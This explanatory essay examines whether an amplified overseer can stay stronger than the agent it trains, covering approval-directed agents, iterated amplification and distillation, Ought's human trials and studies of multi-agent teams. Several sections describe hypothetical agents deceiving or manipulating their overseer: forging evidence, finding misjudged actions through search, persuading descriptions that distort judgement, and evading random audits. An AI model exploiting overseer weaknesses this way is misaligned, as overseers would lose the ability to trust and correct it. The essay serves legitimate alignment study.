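# Whether an amplified overseer can stay stronger than the agent it evaluates

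## The overseer, the agent and the claim that the overseer stays ahead

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs. For example, a model writes several answers to a question, people mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. The system being trained is the agent. The overseer does the scoring and may be a person, another model, or a person helped by models. This works as long as the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once the agent's work is too difficult for the overseer to judge, training rewards outputs that look good to the overseer, even if they are not good.

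Researchers call the task of supervising such work scalable oversight. In one family of proposals, an overseer that is struggling could get help from copies of the agent. Several copies with time to think should outperform a single copy that answers at once, so the overseer would stay stronger than the agent however capable the agent became, and would catch any attempt to exploit its judgement.

### Approval-directed agents

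Much early writing on AI safety assumed that a powerful AI would pursue a goal, and asked how to give it the right one. In December 2014, Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, proposed a different design. His essay is preserved as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, an online reference site with many pages on AI alignment. In it, an AI agent called Arthur estimates, for each action it could take, the rating that a human called Hugh would give the action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action a with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], where R(a) is Hugh's rating and E[R(a)] is its average over everything Arthur thinks Hugh might conclude.

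Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. A goal-directed agent instead ranks actions by how well it expects their outcomes to satisfy a fixed goal. The difference matters most for deception. An agent whose goal is to have Hugh's approval next week has a reason to trick or pressure him in the meantime. An approval-directed agent in effect submits the plan "trick Hugh" to Hugh as he is now, and he rates it poorly. Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, credits this reading to a 2018 analysis by the alignment researcher Abram Demski.

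In the simplest version that Christiano described, a question-answering system estimates the grade from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to grade it. A program goes through the possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected grade, so Hugh does not have to rate every action in person.

An overseer who knows more than the agent can also cause trouble if the ratings ignore that difference. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggested two fixes. Hugh can grade by what Arthur knew, giving a crossing a high rating only if Arthur had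 good reason to think it safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a safe crossing gets 1, a needless detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, then crossing still averages 0.99, but the detour now has a higher expected rating, so Arthur turns back.

The idea was still in use in 2025, when Farquhar, Lindner and Shah described MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The method trains an agent to look only a short way ahead and relies on the overseer's approval to account for later consequences. It is meant to produce agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict, even when people could not recognise bad behaviour.

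### The weaker party sets the limit

Approval-direction limits how well Arthur can perform, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to Arthur and, by Arthur's estimate, to Hugh. In Christiano's formulation, the decisions can therefore be no better than the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. If Arthur can predict Hugh's every rating, it does exactly what Hugh would have told it to do, and its further ability goes unused. Christiano illustrated this with chess, where Arthur ought to play good moves but will instead play moves that Hugh thinks are good. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in his Alignment Newsletter that an agent that plays this way probably still loses to Garry Kasparov.

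In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano used email to show how soon a person's judgment can fall short. An AI might send whichever email its user would call the best one. But a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know far better than the user which kind gets a reply, and the user rates the email without that knowledge. The user could wait for the reply and then judge the whole exchange, or look back after three years and ask how the AI's decisions affected the friendship. Hindsight makes judging easier, but it also gives the AI more room to manipulate whatever the user is judging by. Some tasks are too hard for people to judge from the start. Christiano said that if an AI drafts two infrastructure bills, it is very hard for a person to know which is better, and a thousand people reading them might not be able to tell either.

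Byrnes argues that an AI inventing new nanotechnology will consider plans in terms that no present human understands, and that a model of a present human cannot rate a plan the human could not follow.

Hugh wants Arthur partly to save labour, since one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. More interestingly, Hugh can be much more capable when rating Arthur's decisions than when doing the job himself. He can spend far longer on each decision than would be practical if he were making it. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices each second and each reflects Hugh's considered judgement, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Computers and assistants can also help Hugh with the rating. Once Arthur is good enough, it can advise Hugh or oversee its own successor.

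Extra thinking time has its own drawbacks. Christiano worried that a person who thinks for a very long time, or who finds himself inside a thought experiment, may come to care about different things, so he preferred a Hugh who deliberates for a few hours at his desk. Training also limits the time available, as Christiano noted about a year later in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. If Arthur is to learn from examples of Hugh's judgement, real people working with real AI systems have to produce them, perhaps for a week at a time. Most of the extra strength therefore has to come from the AI systems.

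### Bootstrapping

*Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a short companion piece on Arbital, describes Christiano's method for getting a strong overseer from weak agents. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. Given plenty of time, that agent can oversee one that is slightly smarter still. This repeats until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits how capable the agent can be.

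An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if the action were not carried out and he were asked to rate it instead. Hugh may ask Arthur questions while deciding. He also oversees the instance of Arthur that answers, and may consult Arthur again to do so, and so on. Although this regress is infinite, the scheme can be run on examples. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some chance that Hugh actually rates it, and his ratings train a model of his judgement. Arthur is not much help to Hugh at first, but as Arthur learns, the two together become a better judge, which then trains Arthur further.

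Suppose a teacher (the overseer) marks the history essays of a student (the agent) who has become too good for the teacher to fault unaided. The teacher calls in a dozen copies of the student. One checks the dates, another checks the quotations, others look for evidence that the essay leaves out, and the teacher decides the mark from their reports. Amplification means making an overseer more capable in this way, by letting it consult many copies of the current agent, or by letting it think for longer. The student then practises until they can write, in a single sitting, an essay that the teacher and the copies together would rate highly. This step is distillation, which means training one fast agent to reproduce the slow amplified overseer, or to earn its approval. Next term, copies of the improved student help with the marking, and the cycle repeats, which makes it iterated amplification.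 An exploit is an output that earns a high rating because of an error in the overseer and not because it is good. An essay built on a forged letter would be an exploit if neither the teacher nor the copies could spot the forgery.

Christiano described the whole scheme in these terms in an October 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. At the start of training, the human is smarter than the AI and can simply teach it. As the AI approaches human ability, the human uses several copies of it as assistants. Christiano hoped this would preserve the AI's good intentions and allow the overseer "to always be smarter than the AI they're trying to train". Late in the process, the human contributes very little, and a few copies of the current AI together oversee the next.

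### How large a lead the overseer needs

In a late 2018 opinion in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah argued that an overseer may need to be only slightly smarter than an approval-directed agent. The overseer tells the agent what to do, notices when it makes a mistake or pushes a rule of thumb too hard, and corrects it as they go. Pointing a goal-directed agent at the correct goal, Shah argued, takes an extremely intelligent overseer, because a slightly wrong goal may look right. With an approval-directed agent, developers could begin with a human overseer and a subhuman AI and raise the ability of both together. This bootstrapping would be hopeless if the overseer had to be vastly more intelligent than the agent, since each step adds only a little.

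Christiano had given a reason to think the demand on the overseer is modest. To rate an action well enough to guide an AI, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows, whereas rating a whole possible future might require understanding billions of years of it. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is more likely to hold it on the AI's evidence, with at least as much thought as the AI can give the question, but it does not have to find out where the diamond actually is.

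That argument assumes that the overseer has the AI's evidence, and Shah's opinion stated the same condition in brackets. *Informed oversight* (2016), by the LessWrong contributor jessicat, had already described the lack of that evidence as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, because an overseer can struggle to supervise a reward-maximizing agent even when the overseer is smarter. In the school example, the student who slipped the forged letter into the essay knows that it is forged, but a cleverer marker who sees only the essay may not.

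An agent that searches long enough can also find actions that a smarter overseer misjudges. In the discussion of Christiano's republished essay, one participant agreed that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the candidate actions, and added that this was the idea of iterated amplification. But the participant conceded that even a dumb generator will come across actions that Hugh misjudges if the search goes on for long enough. Suppose Hugh wildly overrates one action in a million, and the agent takes whichever action he rates highest. If the agent considers ten actions, it will almost never come across one that he wildly overrates, but if it considers ten million, it will find about ten and very probably choose one of them. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later made a general objection, on similar grounds, to agents that optimize a grader's verdict.

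Another commenter had imagined the extreme case, in which an unlimited computer shows a perfect simulation of Hugh every possible course of action and ends up with one whose description brainwashes him into approving. A reply in the thread said that the damage would come from describing the actions to Hugh, and that carrying them out need not have any bad consequence. This is true, but it is limited reassurance if Hugh's approval decides what the agent does next. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* lists the same hazard, that training on human ratings favours actions that distort a person's judgement when the person merely looks at them. Christiano acknowledged that some safety researchers regarded this as a deal-breaker.

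### Six conditions

"The overseer is smarter than the agent" therefore covers several separate claims, and the safety argument needs every one of them. The sections that follow examine them in this order:

1. Copies add up. Several copies of an agent, or one copy with much more time, judge better than a single copy working quickly.
2. The trained agent ends up weaker than the overseer that trained it.
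3. The overseer knows whatever the agent knows about how good an output is.
4. An overseer that is both stronger and well informed recognises exploits when the agent produces them.
5. All of this holds at every moment of training, including the stretches between one strengthening of the overseer and the next.
6. The overseer is cheap enough that developers will actually use it.

Christiano's hope that the overseer will always be smarter depends on the conditions about copies, the trained agent and every moment of training. Being smarter does not by itself give the overseer the agent's knowledge, and in *Abstract approval-direction* Christiano called it a big open question whether a week or so with AI assistants leaves a person well enough informed to evaluate an AI's decisions. Cost belongs on the list because developers compete. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano called competitive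 pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem at all, because developers who could take their time could be careful, whereas developers in a race will be drawn to whichever system works best.

Byrnes thinks the scheme fails before most of these conditions come into play, because the training methods behind iterated amplification would never yield an AI powerful enough to do much good or harm. Whether its overseer could keep up would then matter little. Byrnes still keeps the idea of approval, and looks for a working model of it in human pride. People who admire someone honest often stay honest even when nobody could catch them, because when they consider lying, they imagine what that person would think.

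## Building a stronger overseer from copies of the agent

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei of OpenAI turned the bootstrapping idea into a training procedure and ran it on small problems. They call the human expert H and the agent X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H and several copies of X working together on one problem. X learns to answer questions, and an overseer's work can be put in that form, for example as "which of these two plans is better?"

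### One round

A single round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and so on up to a fixed number.
4. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
5. Training adjusts X so that, when it receives Q alone, it gives A straight away.

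Steps 1 to 4 are the amplification, and step 5 is the distillation. H only chooses subquestions and combines answers, but would be far too slow to do this for every training example, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. H′ and the copies of X then produce most of the training data. H keeps answering some questions throughout training because X's answers change as it learns, and H′ has to learn how H responds to the new ones.

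Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a city that has to choose between two designs for a public transport system. A shortened version of their question tree looks like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of passengers does each design serve well or badly?
    - How many people will use each one, and can it carry them?
    - How often will each one run late or break down?
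  - Which costs more?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - How much do distant costs matter compared with immediate ones?
  - What could go wrong with each?

H asks only the three questions on the middle level, and a copy of X answers each in one go. The questions below them come from earlier rounds, when H split up questions about cost or usefulness with the help of a weaker X. The current X was trained on the results. Once H has the three answers, H has to weigh them and decide, for example, whether a cheaper system that serves fewer people is the better choice. X has to learn what makes a transport system good from how H weighs the answers, because nobody gives it a separate definition.

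Each round adds a level to the tree, so the number of people whose work X can do grows quickly. At the start X answers at random, so H works alone, and X learns to do roughly what one H can do. If H always asks three subquestions and training loses no ability, the next version of X does the work of four people, the one after that 13, and the tenth 29,524. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, expresses the loop as a recursion, A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the agent after n rounds and the human H takes part in every round.

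### How the overseer is supposed to keep its lead

Training loses some of the amplified agent's strength, and the safety argument depends on that loss. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, each round produces an agent that is stronger than the previous agent but much weaker than the amplified version of that previous agent.

Examining every output thoroughly enough to catch deception would be impractical, so the overseer audits outputs at random and punishes deception severely. Suppose a successful deception earns the agent a reward of 1 and the overseer audits one output in a hundred. The penalty must then exceed 99 to make the expected reward from deception negative. This works only if audits catch the deception, which is why it matters that the overseer is stronger than the agent.

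A small model with invented numbers illustrates how large the loss can be. It represents ability as a single number. Amplification multiplies the agent's ability by a, and distillation keeps a share d of the result. An agent of ability 1 therefore gives an overseer of ability a, which trains a new agent of ability a × d. The table starts from an agent of ability 1 and sets a at 4.

| Round | Overseer (d = 0.5) | New agent (d = 0.5) | Overseer (d = 1.2) | New agent (d = 1.2) |
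|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 19.2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 92.2 | 110.6 |

When d is 0.5, the agent doubles in strength each round and its overseer stays twice as strong as it is. When d is 1.2, the agent improves much faster but ends every round 20% stronger than the overseer evaluating it. The next amplification makes the overseer stronger than the agent again, but this new overseer is built from copies of an agent that had surpassed its previous overseer by the end of training.

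Suppose the overseer is a times as capable as the current agent, and training produces a new agent with d times the overseer's ability. The agent improves only if a × d is greater than 1, and the overseer keeps its lead only if d is less than 1, so d has to lie between 1/a and 1. If a is 4, d can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. But Christiano and colleagues hoped a much smaller advantage would be enough, and wrote that ten copies which together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. In that case a is 1.1, and d has to be between 0.91 and 1. A training method that lost a tenth of the overseer's ability would leave the agent slightly worse after every round. The value of d depends on how developers train the new agent and for how long.

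A single number can't fully describe ability, though. A team of copies might be four times as good as one copy at checking a budget but no better at noticing a misleading half-truth. Training would then reward misleading half-truths even though the overseer was stronger on average. The multiplier may also change as the agent improves, and a team that is good at doing a task may be less good at judging another's attempt.

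### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five algorithmic tasks. In one of them, X gets a list that maps each of 64 items to another item, and must find where a given item ends up after up to 63 moves. To follow an item for 13 moves, H asks one copy of X where it will be after six, asks another copy where it will be after six more, and looks up the last move. The other tasks were to evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables, add up a function over all the inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of the tree that contains a given point. A hand-written program acted as H.

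X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct examples, while the program that stood in for H answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. That difference matters if H is a person, because learning how someone splits up a question takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task.

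The overseer also stayed more accurate than X in the list task, where the researchers charted progress level by level. X always trailed on questions of the same difficulty because it was learning to imitate the overseer. The overseer's accuracy depended on how well X handled easier questions. To answer a 13-move question, the overseer needs two correct six-move answers from X. If X gets 95% of those right, both will be right only about 90% of the time.

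These tasks were bound to favour the method, because the researchers chose problems they already knew how to split. They acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Yudkowsky's objection

They were optimistic about real tasks because organisations often do much better than individuals. Copies of X should also be easier to organise than people. They can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage.

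Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, had disputed this kind of reasoning earlier in 2018. He imagined agents that each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He questioned how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that rests on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. However many notes the agents left one another, each new agent would have only a day to understand them, and there may be no way to explain the method to someone who learned algebra that afternoon. Yudkowsky was also not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

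The agents could get further by following rules that they do not understand. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for producing Chinese replies, so the whole system appears to understand the language. A large enough group of weak agents could run a highly intelligent program the same way. But their good intentions would give no protection, because none of them would know what the program was doing. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a team may never become very capable if every agent has to understand the work, but may become capable of things that none of them would approve of if they don't. The FAQ gives a milder example of good intentions failing. One group of agents, asked to increase YouTube's revenue, decides to aim for more views, and another group achieves this by counting every view three times.

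Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, was a poor comparison. AlphaGo searches ahead for good moves, trains a network to anticipate the results of the search, and then searches again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who won, so wins and losses show whether the program is improving. A team of copies can judge its progress only by its own opinion. Yudkowsky argued that if an agent's thinking would stop improving after a while, amplification could not improve it beyond that point.

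Christiano agreed with much of this. He accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but thought that even people with little time each would eventually arrive at good enough answers. He also accepted that good intentions do not make a team safer if it ends up running a harmful program. He hoped to start with weak agents that contained nothing harmful and combine them in ways that added ability without introducing harm. The two still disagreed about whether thinking can be split up, and he proposed to settle this by testing simple tasks on which they expected different results. He was not certain of the answer himself. In *Prize for probable problems*, a request for objections to his approach, the first obstacle he listed that might make it fail was that amplification may not be able to handle some important parts of thinking.

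### Ought's trials with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments of this kind with human volunteers because the language models of the time could not do open-ended reasoning. It was testing factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a complex problem by dividing it into small parts that each make sense on their own.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a trial from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that one of them would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each volunteer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new. In 48 hours of combined work, they started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code survived to the last of 41 people because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find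 it. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and made most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The volunteers were new to the format and had few chances to practise, so a more experienced group might have done better.

In March 2019, Ought's volunteers switched from dividing the work of producing an answer to dividing the work of checking one, which is closer to what an overseer does. In the trials reported in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one, a new judge with the same limits decided which expert had answered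 honestly. By October, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest expert. One tree of questions was still unfinished after 22 people had worked on 195 assignments over two months.

In a later, simpler trial, Ought (2020) asked experts to read a film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The experts backed each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and other experts added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

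Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than guessing. Judges who checked two-level arguments step by step classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%) when Ought combined their estimates using the best method, which it chose afterwards. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Accuracy fell as low as 55% with other ways of combining the estimates, so the result was sensitive to that choice.

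Some mistakes arose because the important evidence was spread across the whole review. One critic called a group of activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and a judge who saw only those words could easily believe the false claim that they were in high school. The rest of the review made it clear that they were older, but no short quotation did. This is an everyday version of Yudkowsky's difficulty, since no single judge saw enough of the text to learn what a person reading the whole review would have understood.

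### Teams of model copies

Researchers can now compare a team of actual copies of a model with a single copy. Many of their studies give the single copy as much computation as the whole team, which is a harder test than an overseer has to pass. An amplified overseer may use far more computation than the agent if developers can afford it, so to be stronger, the team only has to beat one copy working under the agent's normal limits.

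*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most directly relevant results. Copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an AI model, worked for 12 hours on each of 12 long tasks, including writing code for graphics chips and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Some copies worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten with no leader, whose members could all read and post on a shared forum.

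The average team outscored the average single copy on all 12 tasks. On a machine learning task, teams averaged 79.0 out of 100 and single copies averaged 52.1. On a task based on the proof of Carleson's theorem, the averages were 23.2 and 3.5. The ratio between the two averages ranged from 1.1 to 6.6 across the tasks. This ratio is only a rough stand-in for the multiplier a, because a score six times as high need not mean six times the ability.

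The Carleson task is also some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. The best of 100 copies working separately scored 19.0, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8. But the team members could read everything on the forum and had 12 hours to do it, and a copy of X that answers one subquestion has neither advantage.

Giving one copy more time helped much less than adding a second copy. On the machine learning task, a single copy averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two copies working together for six hours, the same total working time as one copy working for 12, raised the average by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues tested this on only one task, but it is a poor sign for the idea that a weak agent can oversee a stronger one just by thinking for longer. Adding more copies also stopped helping eventually. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, scores fell when the team grew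 from 64 copies to 100, which they attribute to members copying one another and settling on one solution too early.

In Amplify^H(X), the copies communicate only through H. Wang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in which one copy assigned all the work and collected the reports. On the three tasks they report, these managed teams did worse than teams without a manager and worse than the same number of copies working separately. On a task about tracing the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from one another only through it. A single copy averaged 49.1 on that task, so a managed team might still beat one copy, but 68.4 is the best managed team's score, not the average.

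Other results are more favorable to coordinators. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams equal computation. Teams with a coordinator succeeded at financial analysis 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because team members could research different sources at once. Coordinators also helped contain mistakes. By the researchers' measure of how errors spread, teams whose members worked without cross-checking amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator.

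Every kind of team tested did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, by 39% to 70%. To make an item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. Teams gave these steps to different members, who used up their computation on messages. So an overseer built from a team might be much stronger than the agent on one kind of work and weaker on another.

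Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds more widely, the multiplier a shrinks as the agent improves, and so does the overseer's lead. The threshold is rough, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why splitting up the work can hurt. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same amount of text to reason in, and tested them on questions that require combining several facts. Except at the very smallest allowance, the single agent did as well as the best team or better. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members pass on. The members write M from C, so M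 can lose information about Y but cannot add any. This gives I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The inequality describes an ideal agent that fully uses everything in C. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up in those cases. The inequality also doesn't limit what extra thinking can get out of the same information, and extra thinking is the main thing that additional copies provide.

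Extra computation does not always help, though. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner, an executor and a critic scored 0.015 higher than a single agent with the same number of calls to the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With two to three times the computation, the team only matched the single agent, with both scoring 0.739. This is stronger evidence against amplification than a failure with equal computation would be.

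*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports small gains from teams of models on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions. Models that discussed one another's answers scored 1.3 percentage points higher than a single model that answered repeatedly and took the most common answer, with a similar amount of computation. A design that combined drafts from several models gained 2.7 points.

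Teams can make good use of far more computation when a task divides cleanly and a computer can check the parts. *WybeCoder* (2026) is a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and one version splits the work into subgoals. With GPT-5, extending a single run of that version was worthwhile up to about 1,200 model calls, compared with about 22 for agents that worked through the problem in sequence.

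The tasks in Wang and colleagues' study also came with an automatic scorer, which picked the best attempt. Wang and colleagues note that without one, choosing the best team would be a separate problem. Developers need an overseer mainly for work that has no such scorer. For that work, H has to decide which copy's report to believe, and copies of the same model may all have made the same mistake.

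## What is lost and gained when the agent is trained from the overseer

The next agent learns from the answer H settles on, but it rarely acquires exactly the overseer's ability. The distillation gap is the difference in ability between the amplified overseer and the agent trained from it.

If the gap in ability between the overseer and the agent is too wide, the agent stops improving. If the gap closes or reverses, the overseer must evaluate an agent at least as capable as itself. It may still catch some bad outputs, but the safety argument no longer gives any reason to expect this.

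The procedure doesn't guarantee that the new agent ends up weaker than its overseer. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In the version he examined, the overseer inspects the agent whenever the target of training changes, so the overseer is always at least as strong as whatever the agent is learning to copy. But the agent may become stronger than its target, for example by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Suppose an overseer multiplies numbers by splitting the work among copies and runs out of time beyond 20 digits. An agent that works out a quicker method from the examples might manage 30. Hubinger thought that developers would need this kind of compression to compete.

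### Copying the overseer or earning its approval

Developers can distil an overseer into an agent in two ways. In imitative amplification, the overseer answers a question and the agent learns to match that answer as closely as possible. In approval-based amplification, the agent writes its own answer and the overseer rates it. In the school example, the student either learns to reproduce the essay that the teacher and assistants would have written, or writes an essay and gets a mark.

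Imitation is attractive for safety because an agent that does only what its overseer would do will not plot against people unless the overseer would. Christiano granted this in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, but argued that the guarantee fails when the agent cannot do what the overseer does.

His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot matches the person most closely by failing every time.

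The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, gives the same result. It averages log(p/q) over the robot's actions, where p is the robot's probability of an action and q is the person's. If the robot always fails, the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, q is zero for that action and the divergence is infinite. Minimising the divergence therefore trains the robot to always fail, although anyone watching would prefer the slow success.

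Iterated amplification will eventually produce an overseer that the trained model lacks the capacity to imitate, because the overseer grows with every round while the model can represent only so much. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often questioned Christiano's proposals, described a 2019 email discussion in which Christiano called this a big problem with imitation. The model's closest imitation may then not be a good answer. For instance, an agent that cannot follow a long proof may learn to copy the layout and confident tone of one.

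Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It could raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning well, then back off and try another way. Christiano had explored a related idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which an evaluator called Eva judges attempts by Hugh and Arthur. Arthur can learn a task if the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities is enough to do it. In the block example, Hugh would have to stack slowly so that the robot had a success it could copy.

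Later work on language models supports the idea that teaching is a separate skill. Researchers trained small models specifically to write explanations for other models to learn from. On mathematics and science problems, these small teachers produced better students than far larger models did, even when the student was much bigger than the teacher. An overseer that gets stronger each round may therefore not get better at teaching the agent.

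### Why Christiano and Ought moved to approval

Approval avoids the robot's difficulty, because a person who sees the blocks stacked slowly can give the attempt a high rating. The overseer only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one, so the agent can find answers the overseer would never have written. Hubinger counted this as an advantage. If people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, an agent trained on approval may contribute arguments that no human would have thought of. Ratings may also teach more per example than an automatic measure of how closely two answers match.

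In 2019, as part of the same move, Ought switched from dividing the work of answering to dividing the work of checking. Dividing the checking gives the agent a rating to maximise instead of an answer to imitate.

William Saunders, who took part in the email discussion, said that approval also made experiments with people easier, because of the size of the question trees involved and because researchers could use experts who knew the whole tree. Saunders still leaned towards using imitation wherever possible and approval for tasks that were much easier to handle that way.

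### Hubinger's case for imitation

Hubinger preferred imitation because researchers can say what perfect imitation would produce. An agent that perfectly imitates a person consulting copies of the agent would behave like a person consulting people, who consult more people, and so on. Christiano calls this imaginary tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH might still go wrong, but each part is a person following instructions, so researchers can reason about how the parts will behave.

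Under perfect approval-based training, the agent gives whatever answer a person would rate highest. That person consults an older agent, which gives whatever answer another person would rate highest, and so on down the tree. Judging whether the tree is safe means predicting how all these models behave, when training has rewarded each of them for fooling its rater if it can. Hubinger also worried about ideas that are convincing at first but turn out to be useless. If their faults take years to appear, approval-based training will look better than it is.

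He did think approval might help with oversight in one way, because agents that had learned to give people useful information could better assist those people in checking the next agent.

An overseer could get some of the safety of imitation by writing its own answer first and then rating how closely the agent's answer matches. Hubinger was sceptical of this too, because the overseer still reads the agent's answer, which could change how the overseer thinks about the question.

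Dai objected that reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on ratings, would eventually find any weakness in the overseer and strengthen behaviour that exploited it. Christiano replied that developers have to fix such weaknesses anyway, because a competitive agent needs to search through many possible actions for the best one when people use it, and the overseer's own copies also do some searching. He suggested limiting how far training could move the agent from its attempted imitation, though he called this tricky. Dai thought a search run by the overseer would be safer than one run by the training process, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to consider, while the training process follows rules that a designer fixed in advance.

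Saunders doubted that imitation was as distinct from approval as Hubinger suggested. If a person in the tree may ask for the text that people would approve of most, the imitated process includes the same search that makes approval dangerous. Developers would have to forbid such requests, which could make the system much less capable. Hubinger accepted that the tree might be uncompetitive, which he said he thought was more likely than its being unsafe.

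In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including arguments by Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Hubinger and colleagues. They concluded that all six are flawed. Their conclusion may not apply to an agent trained to imitate an amplified overseer, because that overseer is a person working with many copies of a machine.

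It also stops applying once training goes beyond imitation. Byrnes gave the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man by imitating people who were kind to the ghosts, then keeps improving through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning doesn't reward kindness, so the agent may lose it. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning, as Christiano proposed, has the same problem, because the agent's good behaviour then depends on the overseer's ratings.

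### Small losses over many rounds

An agent's faults can pass into the overseer made from its copies, and from there into the next agent. If each round preserves 99% of the agent's reliability, about 90% is left after ten rounds, about 60% after 50, and about 37% after 100.

How much this matters depends on the number of rounds. If the agent doubles in ability each round, a thousandfold improvement takes ten rounds. If it gains 5% each round, the same improvement takes 142 rounds and leaves only 24% of the original reliability. Small steps help people keep track of the agent, but they give errors more chances to build up.

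Amplification can make decisions less reliable before training starts. Christiano gave the example of combining decisions so that the result fails about 10% of the time, although each decision is much more reliable. This happens if ten decisions all have to be right and each goes wrong 1% of the time. If the failure rate rose tenfold every round, it would go from one in a million to roughly one in ten after five rounds.

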